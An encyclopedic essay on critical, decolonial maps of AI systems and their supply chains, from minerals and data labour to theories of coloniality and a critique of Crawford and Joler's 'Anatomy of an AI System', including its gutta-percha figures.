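# Mapping AI systems and their supply chains from a decolonial perspective

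## What a critical map of an AI system is

A critical map of an AI system is a drawing or written account that traces the system back to the mines, factories, power stations and offices it depends on. Its makers assume that every map involves choices and has political effects. Researchers, artists, journalists and workers have produced a good number of these maps since 2018, and many of these mapmakers argue that the routes they trace repeat patterns established under colonial rule.

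### What one question draws on

When someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a tablecloth, the question travels by cable to a data centre, a building full of computers. There, a model composes the answer a fragment of a word at a time. A model is a very large set of numbers that engineers have adjusted until the program can continue a text plausibly. The process takes seconds, but it depends on specialised chips and the minerals in them, electricity, water, an enormous store of text, and the labour of people who prepared and checked that text. Some years later, the hardware becomes waste.

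Most of the chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which do many simple calculations at once. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading GPUs, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, as Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger (2025) explain in *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains*. TSMC prints the circuits onto thin discs of silicon with machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can build.

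Before that, miners dig up ore, and smelters and refineries turn it into usable metal. For *From FLOPs to Footprints* (2025), Falk, Corrêa and colleagues took apart one Nvidia A100, a GPU released in 2020, ground it to powder and dissolved the powder in acid. They found 32 elements, chiefly copper, iron, tin, silicon and nickel. Nvidia has newer designs now, so the exact composition will have changed. Nvidia's report on conflict minerals, which Muldoon and colleagues cite, covers 259 suppliers for tantalum, tin and gold alone.

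Data centres run the chips day and night, and many use water for cooling. Anyone mapping an AI system has to decide whether to show what they use per question or per place. In August 2025 Google estimated that a median text question to its Gemini chatbot uses 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops. Ritchie (2025), in *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT or Gemini?*, points out that Google did not publish the spread around that median, so outsiders cannot tell how long an answer it represents. Even when use per question is small, use in one place can be large. Data centres take about 20% of the metered electricity in Ireland and 25% in the US state of Virginia, according to figures in *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025), though they do much besides AI.

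The text comes mostly from the internet. GPT-3, the model ChatGPT was developed from, was trained on roughly 570 gigabytes of text from filtered web pages, Wikipedia and two collections of books of uncertain origin. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, stopped publishing even these details about its training data when it released GPT-4.

Besides raw text, AI systems need data work, in which people label images, flag violent passages, choose the better of two answers, and check what the model produces. Engineers use the workers' rankings to train the model to favour the kind of answer people preferred. Some data workers find tasks through online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Others work for outsourcing firms, which hire people to do tasks for client companies, often in another country (the industry calls this business process outsourcing, or BPO). One such firm, Sama, paid Kenyan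 workers less than $2 an hour to label harmful content for OpenAI.

Eventually the hardware fails, or newer chips make it uneconomic to run. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes much of the waste to the rapid succession of chip generations, and lists lead solder, cadmium and mercury among the hazards in old circuit boards. The amount of waste depends heavily on how long a chip lasts. Falk and colleagues divide the number of calculations in a training run by the number one GPU can usefully perform in its lifetime. Assuming a life of one to three years, they conclude that training GPT-4 would use up between 1,174 and 8,800 A100s. But Muldoon and colleagues report that the big cloud companies have been extending the life of their servers to six years. If GPUs lasted that long, the lower figure would halve.

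### Surveys, maps and the taking of land

Critical cartography is the study and making of maps on the premise that every map reflects choices and interests and has political effects. Much of it began as criticism of how states and empires had used surveying.

Colonial surveyors measured coasts and rivers, left out the people who farmed or hunted there, and drew boundaries. Once an office had filed the map, officials and settlers treated those boundaries as facts about the land. Colonial law called territory it treated as ownerless *terra nullius*, and maps that showed no inhabitants made that claim easier to believe. Nancy Lee Peluso (1995), in *Whose Woods Are These?*, finds an older source for this practice in Europe, where owners of great estates in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries left settlements off their maps as they enclosed common land. Once courts began to accept maps as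 evidence in land disputes, landowners with maps had an advantage over villagers without them.

Critical cartographers return most often to J. B. Harley's essay *Deconstructing the Map* (1989). Harley, a geographer and historian of cartography, attacked the belief that map-making is an objective science that gets steadily closer to the truth. He drew on the French philosophers Michel Foucault, who argued that power runs through all knowledge, and Jacques Derrida, who read texts for what their margins and omissions reveal.

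According to Harley, Western map-makers follow technical rules about measurement and scale, which they write down, and social rules, which they mostly fail to notice. His example is a 1652 survey of Paris, on which the king's engineer drew churches and great mansions as recognisable buildings and private houses as identical dots. Harley called this rule "the more powerful, the more prominent". Nobody had to intend it, because everyone in that society took it for granted that a mansion mattered more than a house.

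Harley then extended his argument to maps in general, including the plainest ones. He saw selecting, omitting, simplifying, classifying and choosing symbols as means of persuasion, and so concluded that "all maps state an argument about the world". Following an earlier study by Denis Wood and John Fels, he noted that the official highway map of North Carolina includes a motorist's prayer, the state bird and a list of tourist sights. He added that drivers can still use it to get from A to B. A map can be biased even when all its measurements are right, though arguments about bias and accuracy are easily confused.

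Harley also distinguished between external and internal power in maps. Ministers, monarchs and armies exercise external power when they commission maps, censor them and use them to govern. Internal power belongs to the cartographers, who decide what the categories are and what counts as a feature. Both kinds were present in colonial North America. Harley wrote that Europeans could easily draw lines across the territories of Indian nations "without sensing the reality of their ...". The lines then let them claim the land.

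### Counter-maps

Peluso accepted most of this but not what she took to be Harley's conclusion, that maps serve only the powerful. Her evidence came from Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo. A 1967 law had put all state forest there under the national government, and by the end of 1989 logging companies were working 294 concessions in Kalimantan. Between 1981 and 1985 officials drew up forest maps that sorted the land into six classes by factors such as slope, rainfall and erosion risk. The maps took no account of who already claimed the forest, or even of the existing vegetation.

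*Mapping Customary Land in East Kalimantan, Indonesia* (Sirait, Prasodjo and colleagues, 1994) describes a method that combined oral histories, sketch maps and satellite positioning in one village. The sketches recorded how villagers themselves talked about their land, and the team used software to match them to the official maps. The team found that villagers kept 66% of their land as protected forest and farmed about 4%. They reserved one part for the village council's building needs and another for widows and orphans. The government had meanwhile allotted more than half of the village's land to a nature reserve and a timber company without anyone visiting it. Peluso reports that the foresters disliked a newer, more accurate government survey because it reduced the territory under their control.

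Peluso called maps like the villagers' "counter-maps", meaning maps made by or for people whom official maps leave out, to support their claims. She thought the villagers' map worked because they had adopted the state's own techniques. Officials who had spent heavily on satellite mapping could not easily dismiss a map made the same way.

Peluso also saw drawbacks. Software and training are expensive, so villagers come to depend on activists and foreign experts. She worried more that a map could "freeze" custom, which had always been flexible. Many rights in Kalimantan apply to trees rather than land, and each tree in an old fruit forest may have a different set of owners. Drawing these rights as plots of land would start quarrels, so she advised mapping the outer boundary and leaving the inside blank. She thought the danger of freezing custom was limited, because people can redraw maps just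 as they can rewrite laws.

Counter-maps have had mixed results, and seem to need an official or a judge who is willing to consider them. In the village's case, the minister refused a request to give the reserve a status that would allow traditional uses. In a ruling quoted by Fadzilah Majid Cooke, a judge across the border in Sarawak, Malaysia, relied on a map that a surveyor had made with the people of a longhouse, and found that they and their ancestors had farmed, fished and hunted on the disputed land. Tilley (2020), in *The Impulse is Cartographic*, returned to Peluso's "optimistic" account twenty-five years later and stressed the limits of counter-mapping where states and companies keep expanding into new land.

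### Three things called maps

Writers on AI use "map" to mean a geographical map, a diagram or a book, and each suits different purposes.

A geographical map shows where each thing is. Globaia's *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure* (2026), for example, is a detailed interactive world map that follows one chatbot question through 15 countries and 394 sites, from quartz deposits to AI companies. A reader can see which town has the mine and which government has authority over it. Wages, contracts and ownership are harder to put on such a map because they have no location of their own. A dot can also mislead, because Globaia used a company's headquarters when it had no specific site for that company.

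Harley's way of reading works well on this map. Globaia sorted the supply chain into ten layers, and none of them is for data workers, training data or discarded hardware. It also gave every stage a risk score, with points for a sole supplier, a bottleneck or exposure to export controls, but none for harm to miners or to people living near a plant. "Risk" here means the risk that the chips stop arriving. Globaia's choice to map that risk is reasonable, but a union of data workers would have chosen differently.

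A diagram of relations, like an underground railway map, shows only what connects to what, not distance or location. Muldoon and colleagues arrange AI production this way, as four linked spheres: infrastructure, preparation, deployment and e-waste. The form suits loops, such as when a company keeps refining a model that customers are already using. It can also include data workers wherever they live. Its weakness is that, unless the designer adds quantities, a line from a mine to a chip looks the same whether it represents a gram of metal or a shipload. The line also doesn't show whose land the mine is on.

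A critical map can also take the form of a written atlas, which may contain hardly any maps. The best known is Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021), which an environmental brief from Bowdoin College summarizes as treating AI as "a planetary industrial system built on layers of extraction". In prose, a writer can explain how a mine came to be where it is, quote the people who work there, and admit doubt, all of which are difficult with dots and lines. But readers see only what the writer chooses to cover, and they are less likely to notice a country missing from a book than a blank patch on a world map.

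### Critical mapping meets decolonial thought

Critical cartographers had mostly written about land and states, while decolonial thinkers studied coloniality, the patterns of power that arose under colonialism and outlast it. The two approaches came together piecemeal in the study of AI after 2018, around the shared idea of extraction. A large diagram of Amazon's Echo, a voice-controlled speaker, was published that year. It set mining, labour and data side by side and compared them with colonial precedents such as the forced mining of silver in Bolivia. Crawford's atlas followed in 2021.

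Disputes over land brought critical mapping of AI closer to Peluso's subject. In Chile, residents of Santiago have fought the construction of a Google data centre, and communities in the Atacama Desert have resisted lithium mining, which uses a great deal of water. In a 2024 study that Muldoon and colleagues take up, Sebastián Lehuedé argued that for these communities water is part of their way of being, not just a resource they own. A map that shows water only as litres per day would miss that. The Indonesian planners similarly recognised villagers' claims to certain trees, but not to the forest as a territory.

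The AI maps described here still differ from the Kalimantan maps in who made them. In Kalimantan, villagers supplied the sketches and the categories. Academics, artists and a cartography group made the AI maps, which show miners and data workers only as subjects, if they include them at all.

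## Colonialism, coloniality and data colonialism

Colonialism is rule over a people by an outside power that appropriates its land, labour and wealth. Very little of the AI supply chain is colonial today by that definition. Kenya, where Sama's workers labelled harmful text for OpenAI, has governed itself since 1963, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a major source of minerals for electronics, has done so since 1960. Mapmakers who call the supply chain colonial usually mean something other than rule by an outside power, and scholars have coined several terms for it since about 1990. Writers often use these terms interchangeably, although a mine or data set may fit one term and not another.

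### What outlasted colonial rule

The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano introduced the term "coloniality" around 1990, in an essay known in English as *Coloniality and Modernity/Rationality* (2007). He wrote that colonialism as a formal political order had mostly ended, first in the Americas and then, after the Second World War, in Asia and Africa, but that it had left behind a ranking of people. The colonisers had sorted the populations they conquered into "Indians", "Negroes" and other groups, and had come to treat the differences between them as biological. They had also assigned work by group, so that a person's supposed race largely determined whether they would be a wage earner, a merchant, a serf or a slave. Quijano used "coloniality" to name this pattern of power, which outlasted colonial rule.

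Quijano's evidence is that the large majority of the world's exploited people still belong to the groups the colonisers classified. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because former colonies hold most of the world's population anyway. His argument would be supported if people from those groups did more of the worst-paid work than their share of the population predicts. His essay gives no figures on this, but anyone with good wage data could check.

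He also thought that coloniality could work without a foreigner in charge. He described what followed colonial rule as an association between the dominant groups of unequal countries, "rather than an imposition from the outside". A local owner or official can therefore profit from the arrangement and help run it.

Much of the essay is about knowledge. Colonisers began by suppressing local ways of producing it, while taking whatever knowledge they could use in mining, farming and engineering. Then they imposed their own ways of producing knowledge, and taught them selectively to people they wanted in their service. Eventually they needed less force, because people wanted European culture as a way to gain power.

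Quijano traced the justification for all this to a picture of knowledge he found in Descartes, in which a lone thinker, the subject, examines a separate object. Europeans cast themselves as subjects and other peoples as objects. He noted that European anthropologists studied everyone else, while hardly anyone studied the West, except in parodies such as a well-known piece on the rituals of the "Nacirema" ("American" spelled backwards). Quijano objected to treating one region's outlook as everyone's, but he did not reject reason itself. He hoped that exchange between cultures would produce a rationality with a better claim to be universal.

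### The colonial matrix of power

Walter Mignolo, an Argentine literary scholar at Duke University in the United States, built Quijano's idea into a larger theory. "Coloniality", as Mignolo explains in his essay *Coloniality*, is short for "colonial matrix of power". In *The Darker Side of Western Modernity* (2011) he credits Quijano with dividing the matrix into four connected domains of control:

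- the economy, which includes land, labour and natural resources;
- authority, which includes political institutions and armies;
- gender and sexuality, where the family and schooling do much of the work;
- knowledge and subjectivity, meaning what counts as knowledge and how people learn to see themselves.

Ideas about race and about male authority support all four, according to Mignolo, by making the arrangement look natural.

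A single act can fall into several domains. When Indonesian officials drew up the forest maps of Kalimantan, they tightened their hold on land (economy) through a state survey (authority) that ignored villagers' claims (knowledge). These officials served an independent state, not a colonial power, and Quijano and Mignolo use the term "coloniality" for this kind of situation.

Mignolo and his colleagues debated for about ten years whether nature should be a fifth domain or stay under the economy, where Quijano had put it. The Aymara and Quechua peoples of the Andes had no concept of nature as separate from human beings. They spoke of Pachamama, roughly "mother earth", and saw themselves as within it. Mignolo argues that Spanish writers such as the Jesuit José de Acosta, who published a natural history of the Indies in 1590, replaced Pachamama with a separate "nature", which the Industrial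 Revolution then turned into "natural resources". A mapmaker who classifies the water of the Atacama under "economy" is therefore adopting Quijano's position in this debate.

Mignolo argues that there is no modernity without coloniality. Europeans told a story of salvation, progress and development, and he calls the conquest and slavery that went with it its "darker side". In his account, Spain and Portugal led the colonial matrix of power until about 1750, followed by England, France and Germany until 1945 and the United States until about 2000. Since then, he writes, the matrix has been "shared and disputed by many contenders". He distinguishes "dewesternisation", in which governments such as China's keep the capitalist economy but refuse Western direction, from "decoloniality", in which people seek to leave the matrix altogether.

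Mignolo treats the colonial matrix of power as the underlying structure of Western civilisation and says that nobody can observe it from outside. If he is right, calling an AI system colonial does little to distinguish it from a railway or a university. Quijano's narrower claim about who does which work is more useful for mapping.

### Terms for the digital economy

In *Digital colonialism* (2021), Michael Kwet defines the term as the use of digital technology to dominate another nation or territory politically, economically and socially. This power comes from owning software, hardware and network connections.

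Kwet illustrates this with software. Programmers can release code under a free licence, which lets anyone run, study and change it. This suited governments in the Global South, the poorer and mostly formerly colonised countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania, because they could adapt programs without paying a foreign owner. Microsoft resisted when Peru and several African governments looked at free alternatives. Cloud computing then made the licences much less useful. The program now runs on the company's own machines, so users have no copy to change, and the company collects data as they use it. More data can improve the service, which attracts more users, who supply more data. Kwet compares this with colonies that exported raw materials and bought back the manufactured goods.

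Kwet mainly blames the United States. He cites the economist Sean Starrs, who put the American share of profits in software and IT services at 76% and the Chinese share at 10%. Those figures are about five years old, and because they measure profit, they can understate how much countries depend on Chinese technology. A country may depend heavily on a cheap Chinese phone network that earns its owner very little.

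"Data colonialism" sounds similar but differs on the main point, which is how divisions between North and South matter. Nick Couldry, a British sociologist of media, and Ulises Mejias, a communication scholar in New York State, argued in 2019 that companies treat social life everywhere as an open resource that is there for them to use. The legal scholar Julie Cohen has compared this to colonisers declaring land *terra nullius*, or land belonging to no one. Couldry and Mejias wrote that under data colonialism, divisions between North and South or East and West "no longer matter in the same way".

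Couldry and Mejias (2021), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, use the word "colonialism" literally, whereas the geographers Thatcher, O'Sullivan and Mahmoudi proposed "data colonialism" as a metaphor in 2016. Couldry and Mejias describe the taking of data as a new seizure of resources on the scale of the one that began historical colonialism. They argue that plunder and plantations laid the ground for industrial capitalism, and that data may be doing the same for whatever form of capitalism comes next. Data colonialism begins when someone converts part of human life into data to make a profit, so a fitness app that sells its users' pulse readings would count, but a library that only digitises old newspapers would not.

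This can happen anywhere people live, though Couldry and Mejias add that the effects are worst where it overlaps with the legacy of older colonialism. They see two centres of power, China and the West. They accept that companies use far less physical violence than colonisers did, but argue that violence was one method among many and that the core of colonialism was a vision of the world that entitled a few people to its resources.

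Some critics think this treats colonialism as too fixed. Calzati, in *Decolonising "Data Colonialism"* (2020), calls the idea essentialist and says it neglects material history, especially with regard to China. The historian of technology Orit Halpern likewise warns against broad analogies between empires and platforms. Halpern, in *Uneven development*, would prefer researchers to start from particular colonial regimes and their archives, and trace which habits survived, changed or ended. This work is slower, but its results could be mapped.

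Shakir Mohamed of Google DeepMind, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac looked at the algorithms themselves. In 2020 they wrote about "algorithmic coloniality", which Couldry and Mejias summarize as the reproduction of colonial power structures in algorithmic practice. A bank's scoring program would be an example if it marked down applicants from a district to which a colonial government once confined Black residents, even if the bank, the programmers and the data were all local. Mohamed and his colleagues had a more modest aim than Couldry and Mejias. They wanted to reform AI and made practical proposals for doing so.

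Extractivism, finally, is an economic pattern in which value leaves a place or population and mostly becomes profit or benefit elsewhere. Scholars used the word mainly for mines and plantations until theorists such as Sandro Mezzadra and Brett Neilson widened it to cover things without a territory, such as data. The word doesn't imply anything about empire or race, so a capital city can practise extractivism on its own provinces. The media scholars Segura and Waisbord preferred "data extractivism" to "data colonialism" because technology companies don't conquer anyone by force.

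### AI inside the matrix

James Muldoon and Boxi Wu (2023) applied the colonial matrix to AI production as a whole, starting with materials. Countries in the "majority world", their term for the Global South, supply many of the minerals and bear much of the pollution, while wealthy economies take most of the profit. Muldoon and Wu call this a colonial supply chain because, as under colonial rule, the people closest to the ore often get the least from it.

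On labour, Muldoon and Wu see in AI a successor to the world economy Quijano described, in which white people received wages and administrative posts while others worked as serfs or slaves. Stable, well-paid AI jobs, they argue, cluster in Western technology hubs, while companies send the precarious and distressing work abroad. Their third argument, about knowledge, is that developers present AI as universal and neutral when it mostly reflects Western material and values. In ImageNet, an image collection used to train and test many earlier vision systems, 45% of the images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India.

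The argument about knowledge is the easiest to verify, at least for data sets whose contents researchers can access and count. The arguments about materials and labour are harder to prove, because a present inequality and a colonial past can coincide without one having caused the other. Some details also don't fit a simple colonial pattern. Much of the refining and assembly takes place in Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, which are neither Western headquarters nor sources of cheap ore, and in 2022 Mexico reserved its lithium for the state. Muldoon and Wu acknowledge this complexity. They warn against sorting everyone into oppressors and oppressed, and point out that China has both suffered from European power and pursued its own expansion. They also say that they concentrate on the economy and knowledge, which leaves authority and gender for other researchers to examine.

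### How decolonial is data colonialism?

Densua Mumford, a scholar of international relations at Leiden University, raised a different problem in 2022. She found data colonialism useful and convincing as an account of why companies and governments seek data. But she thought it had lost the central point of Quijano's work, that Europeans imagined Europe as the neutral centre from which to judge everything else, and so felt free to destroy other ways of knowing. Couldry and Mejias had written chiefly about the extraction of resources. She complained that their article referred to knowledge only here and there, and wondered why they had not called the idea "data coloniality".

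Her objection has practical consequences. If the problem is that companies take data, a liberal can propose a privacy law and a nationalist can propose keeping the data in the country, without either asking who decided which facts about a person were worth recording or whose categories the database uses. Mumford compares such remedies to the end of colonial rule, which changed the law but left coloniality in place. She adds that race and gender, which are part of the colonial matrix from the start, look like afterthoughts in a theory built from colonialism and capitalism.

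The article Mumford criticised says more about knowledge than her complaint suggests. Couldry and Mejias quote Quijano on how one people's outlook is presented as universal reason, and say that enthusiasts of "Big Data" do the same when they claim that only mass collection can make the world understandable. They call coloniality the most useful concept for studying such justifications, and they want people to resist both the technology and the thinking behind it. Still, Mumford is right about the definition, because a case could meet every element of data colonialism (a company turns life into data for profit) without anyone considering knowledge at all. She did not think this was a fatal flaw, since in her view a theory need not be decolonial to be good.

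### Four cases

The differences are easier to see in particular cases. None of the four below is colonialism in the strict sense.

| Case | Coloniality | Digital colonialism | Data colonialism | Algorithmic coloniality | Extractivism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Kenyan labels data for a US firm | Yes | Yes | Not for the labeller | Depends on the labels | Yes |
| A Chinese company owns a Congolese mine | Yes for Mignolo, less clearly for Quijano | Only through the buyers of the metal | No | No | Yes |
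| An app takes a US teenager's data | Not by itself | No, if the app is American | Yes | Depends on the use | Yes, in the wide sense |
| A national health service shares records with a domestic AI laboratory | Not by itself | Only if foreign firms control the systems | Yes, if the purpose is profit | Depends on the use | Depends on who benefits |

The Kenyan labeller's job fits Quijano's account of labour well. Muldoon and Wu cite take-home pay at Sama of $1.32 to $1.44 an hour, below the $1.52 minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi at the time. Low pay alone doesn't make the job colonial, because many Americans also label data for small sums on online platforms. Coloniality depends on who ends up in which job and why. If the client chose Kenya partly because British rule had left it with many English speakers, the connection to colonialism is fairly direct. Kwet counts African data annotators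 among the people whom digital colonialism exploits. Data colonialism fits the job poorly, because the labeller is selling labour for a wage. The data comes from the lives of the people who wrote the posts or appear in the photographs, and they may live in the United States. Algorithmic coloniality would apply if, for example, the client's list of offensive content classed ordinary Kenyan speech as abuse.

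Extractivism describes the Congolese mine best, provided that most of the value leaves the area. Whether coloniality applies is harder to judge. Quijano named Europeans, their North American descendants and, with some qualification, Japan as the main beneficiaries of the world order, and a Chinese owner is none of these. He did allow for alliances between dominant groups in unequal countries, which could describe a mining company and the officials who grant its licence. Mignolo's account fits more easily, because he expects newcomers to compete for control of the matrix. For Kwet, the owner of the mine matters less than the buyer at the end of the chain. He mentions Congolese minerals because they go into the products of companies such as Apple, which can dictate terms to their suppliers. If the metal went only into cars made and sold in China, his argument about American power would not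 apply.

The theories disagree about the teenager. Couldry and Mejias would treat this as a standard case of data colonialism, as much a seizure of resources as anything in Nairobi. Kwet's term does not apply to an American app, which does not dominate "another nation", and would apply to a Chinese one only if it gave China real power over the United States. Under coloniality, the answer depends on who the teenager is. Simone Browne's *Dark Matters*, which Couldry and Mejias discuss, follows the surveillance of Black people from colonial New York to modern body scanning, and a Black teenager's data may enter a system shaped by that history. It is fair to ask what "colonised" adds to "exploited" for a white teenager from a wealthy suburb, who has no such history.

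Whether the health service's arrangement counts as data colonialism depends mostly on its contract with the laboratory. In a newspaper article quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Big Tech's latest moves raise health privacy fears* (2020), Couldry and a colleague warned of data colonialism in medicine and wanted to "put individual and social need above private profit". On that view, a laboratory that sells what it learns from the records takes part in data colonialism, while a public one that returns its results to the hospitals does not. Whether the arrangement is extractivist depends on much the same facts. If the laboratory trains a diagnostic model on one country's patients and then sells it abroad as a neutral standard, Quijano's criticism of presenting a local outlook as universal also applies, as does the concept of algorithmic coloniality if the model's errors fall on formerly colonised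 peoples.

Kwet would be satisfied if the records were kept in their home country and off American companies' clouds. That would not be enough for Couldry and Mejias, who warn that technological sovereignty can be as much of a threat as data colonialism when governments practise it as nationalism.

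## Maps that take a whole AI system apart

Specialists usually study mines, data work and personal data separately. In *Anatomy of an AI System* (2018), Kate Crawford, a researcher at New York University and Microsoft, and Vladan Joler, an artist and professor in Novi Sad, Serbia, put all three in one diagram. They drew everything they could connect with a single product, the Amazon Echo speaker, from ore to scrap. The Echo is 14.8 centimetres high and has seven microphones. Alexa, a program on Amazon's computers, interprets what the owner says and responds. An essay in 21 parts accompanies the diagram.

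### How to read the diagram

The diagram follows the Echo from left to right through three phases, which Crawford and Joler call birth, life and death. It starts in the Earth's crust, where miners dig up ore, and continues through smelting and refining, component manufacturing, assembly, distribution and the Echo's use. On the right, the owner throws the Echo away, and its metals return to the ground in a dump.

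At the top of the diagram, a user asks the Echo something. Below the user are the device, the network and Amazon's computers. At the bottom is the accumulated knowledge of humanity, in the form of the texts, images and videos that engineers use to train AI. Other consumer technology, such as a toaster, also needs mines and factories, but Crawford and Joler think this bottom layer sets AI apart.

The solder that holds the Echo's chips in place contains tin. Unlicensed divers off the Indonesian island of Bangka suck tin ore from the seabed through tubes. As Crawford explains in *Atlas of AI* (2021), middlemen mix this ore with ore from authorised mines and sell it to companies such as PT Timah, Indonesia's national tin corporation. Timah supplies solder makers, which supply Foxconn, which supplies Amazon. A reader of the diagram would follow the tin to the right one stage at a time, with transport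 between the stages. But nobody can tell whether the tin in a particular Echo came from an unlicensed diver, because the middlemen mixed the ore.

The vertical direction is about data. If a user repeats or rewords a question, Amazon can take this as a sign that Alexa got it wrong the first time, and use it to improve the program. Crawford and Joler therefore describe the user as "simultaneously a consumer, a resource, a worker, and a product". The user has bought a device, supplies voice recordings, and corrects Alexa without pay, though Crawford and Joler don't explain "product". The corrections can reasonably be called work, since Amazon would otherwise have to pay testers for them. But the diagram uses the word "labour" both for rephrasing a question at home and for diving for tin, which have little in common.

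### Triangles inside triangles

Each stage of production on the diagram is a triangle. Its three corners are labour, the product, and the resource that people work on with their tools. Crawford and Joler adapted this from Karl Marx, who saw the worker as a subject, the means of production as an object, and the product as a combination of the two. They added an owner, profit, waste and a list of hazards to each triangle. The hazards range from arsine and phosphine, toxic gases that they link to cancer and miscarriages, to illegal working hours and crowded dormitories.

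The product of one triangle is the resource of the next. Ore is the miner's product and the smelter's raw material, and metal is the smelter's product and the component maker's raw material. The diagram shows this as a line, which Crawford and Joler thought was misleading because the miner seems to disappear once the ore leaves the mine. They preferred to compare the chain to a Sierpinski triangle, which is made by joining the midpoints of a triangle's sides and removing the middle triangle. This leaves three half-size triangles. Repeating the step on each of them leaves nine, then 27, and there are 3ⁿ triangles after *n* rounds.

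In their version, the smallest triangle represents the miner and the ore. It sits inside a larger triangle for metal processing, which sits inside one for components, and the largest triangle, the finished Echo, contains them all. Whoever profits from the Echo therefore profits from all the work that goes into it. Crawford and Joler put Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, at the top "like a pharaoh of ancient Egypt".

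The Sierpinski triangle comparison shows well how one stage of production depends on another, but it handles shared suppliers badly. A smelter with a hundred customers would have to sit inside a hundred triangles at once, and the figure doesn't show how much of the smelter belongs in each. The comparison is also incomplete. Every corner of a true Sierpinski triangle contains smaller triangles, so the labour corner would have to include the people who feed and raise the miner, but Crawford and Joler nest only the materials.

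### A dollar a day

A scale on the left of the diagram shows monthly income, marked every $200 from zero to $16,200. It includes well-paid American jobs, such as senior data scientist, machine learning engineer and chief executive. In the essay, Crawford and Joler cite Amnesty International research that found cobalt miners earned the equivalent of about a dollar a day, or roughly $30 a month, which is just above the bottom of the scale. The scale makes the distance between top and bottom obvious, but it bunches the low-paid together. A miner on $30 and a factory worker on $180 would fall within the same step, although the factory worker earns six times as much.

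Crawford and Joler report that Bezos made an average of $275 million a day in the first five months of 2018. They say a child in a Congolese mine would need more than 700,000 years to earn what he made in one day. The calculation is right if the child earns $1 a day, because 275 million days is about 753,000 years.

The two amounts aren't directly comparable, because the miner's dollar is a wage and the $275 million is a rise in net worth, taken from the Bloomberg Billionaires Index. Bezos's fortune was mostly Amazon shares, whose price was rising. On a day when the shares fell, the same method would show him losing money, and so earning less than the miner.

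The magazine article that Crawford and Joler cite for Bezos's gains also puts the median Amazon employee's salary at $28,000 a year. That employee earns about 77 times as much as the miner, but would still need about 9,800 years to earn what Bezos gained in one day. Most of the gap is therefore between owning a company and working for a wage, wherever the worker lives. This fits Crawford and Joler's Marxist triangle but is weak evidence of a colonial pattern.

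Cobalt is also an awkward choice for this product, because the Echo plugs into the wall and the battery is in a separate mobile base. In her book, Crawford notes that data centres use lithium-ion batteries for backup power, which is a better reason to include battery metals.

### How many trees for a cable?

Crawford and Joler also describe historical precedents, most fully that of gutta-percha, a latex from the South-East Asian tree *Palaquium gutta*. It softens in hot water, hardens as it cools and, unlike rubber, does not crumble in the sea, so Victorian engineers used it to insulate telegraph cables on the ocean floor. Tully (2009), in *A Victorian Ecological Disaster*, argues that the telegraph consolidated nineteenth-century empires that had been won by military force. This history is colonial in the strict sense, because Britain ruled Singapore, where merchants exported the latex,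 and British officials used the cables to communicate with other colonies.

The essay's numbers don't fit together, though. According to Crawford and Joler, a mature tree yielded around 300 grams of latex, the first transatlantic cable (1857) needed about 250 tons, and one ton took around 900,000 trees. But at 300 grams a tree:

- one ton needs 1,000,000 ÷ 300, or about 3,300 trees;
- 250 tons need about 830,000 trees.

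The figure of 900,000 trees is roughly right for the whole cable but about 270 times too high for a ton. At 900,000 trees per ton, the cable would have used up 225 million trees, each yielding about a gram.

Crawford and Joler cite Tully for this passage, but the mistake probably began in a Quartz article, *The story of the humble latex*, which has the same numbers in the same order. The reporter cites Tully for the weights of the cable and the latex in it, takes the yield per tree from "contemporary reports", and calculates 900,000 trees for one ton "by those measures". It looks as though the reporter calculated the number of trees needed for the whole cable but gave it as the number for one ton.

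Crawford repeated the figure in *Atlas of AI*, three years after the essay. Her note cites page 574 of a work by Couldry and Mejias, but the correct source is almost certainly Tully's article, which runs from page 559 to page 579. In the 2018 essay, the note read "Ibid., 574" and came directly after a citation of Tully. For the book, Crawford inserted a note on Couldry and Mejias between the two, and someone apparently replaced "Ibid." with their names instead of Tully's.

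Other published totals vary widely. The history website Brewminate gives 250,000 trees for one Atlantic cable, or about a kilogram of latex per tree if the cable used 250 tons. History Today's *Putting a girdle 'round the globe* gives 300 tons for a transatlantic cable and says this led to the loss of 26 million trees a year in Borneo. At 300 grams each, those trees would have produced 7,800 tons a year. PROSEA, a reference work on South-East Asian plants, puts average world consumption in the early twentieth century at 850 tons a year, but also mentions reports of 14,000 tons a year leaving Singapore. Probably no one can be more exact than "several hundred thousand trees for one cable".

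Crawford and Joler also wrote, wrongly, that the tree was "already extinct" by the time the British banned harvesting in 1883. Crawford softened this to "all but extinct" in her book. Headrick's *Gutta-Percha* (1987) describes the "almost total destruction of the wild trees", and Quartz reports that by the 1880s hardly any were left in Singapore or in some areas of the Malay peninsula. But Kalimantan and Sumatra were still exporting between 4 and 51 tons of this species' latex a year from 1928 to 1938, according to PROSEA. *Gutta percha the untold story*, from Malaysia's forest research institute (FRIM), lists the tree as growing in lowland forests in Peninsular Malaysia, Singapore, Sumatra and Borneo. *Palaquium gutta (Hook.) Baill*, from Singapore's parks board (NParks), classes it as critically endangered in Singapore, but the botanist Peter Wilkie told Quartz that overall it is "no longer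 particularly endangered".

The precedent still holds with the corrected numbers. Companies in the imperial capital stripped forests in and around the colonies for a technology that helped to govern those colonies. But Crawford and Joler say little about the people involved. Malays were already making knife handles and whips from gutta-percha, and in a story that Tully retells (Quartz calls it apocryphal), a Malay gardener showed its properties to a Scottish surgeon in Singapore. If the story is true, it fits Quijano's description of colonisers taking whatever local knowledge they could use. Crawford and Joler start with the English scientist Michael Faraday, who published on the material in 1848, and mention Malay, Chinese and Dayak workers only as underpaid tree fellers.

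Latex for cables could be obtained without killing the trees. The Dutch extracted it from crushed leaves on their plantation in Java. Historians attribute the destruction differently. Headrick's summary names the people who felled the trees, "natives of Malaya, Sumatra, and Borneo", while Tully puts imperialism in his title. A mapmaker who traces the cable back to the forest also has to choose whom or what to name.

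### One ship and fifty million cars

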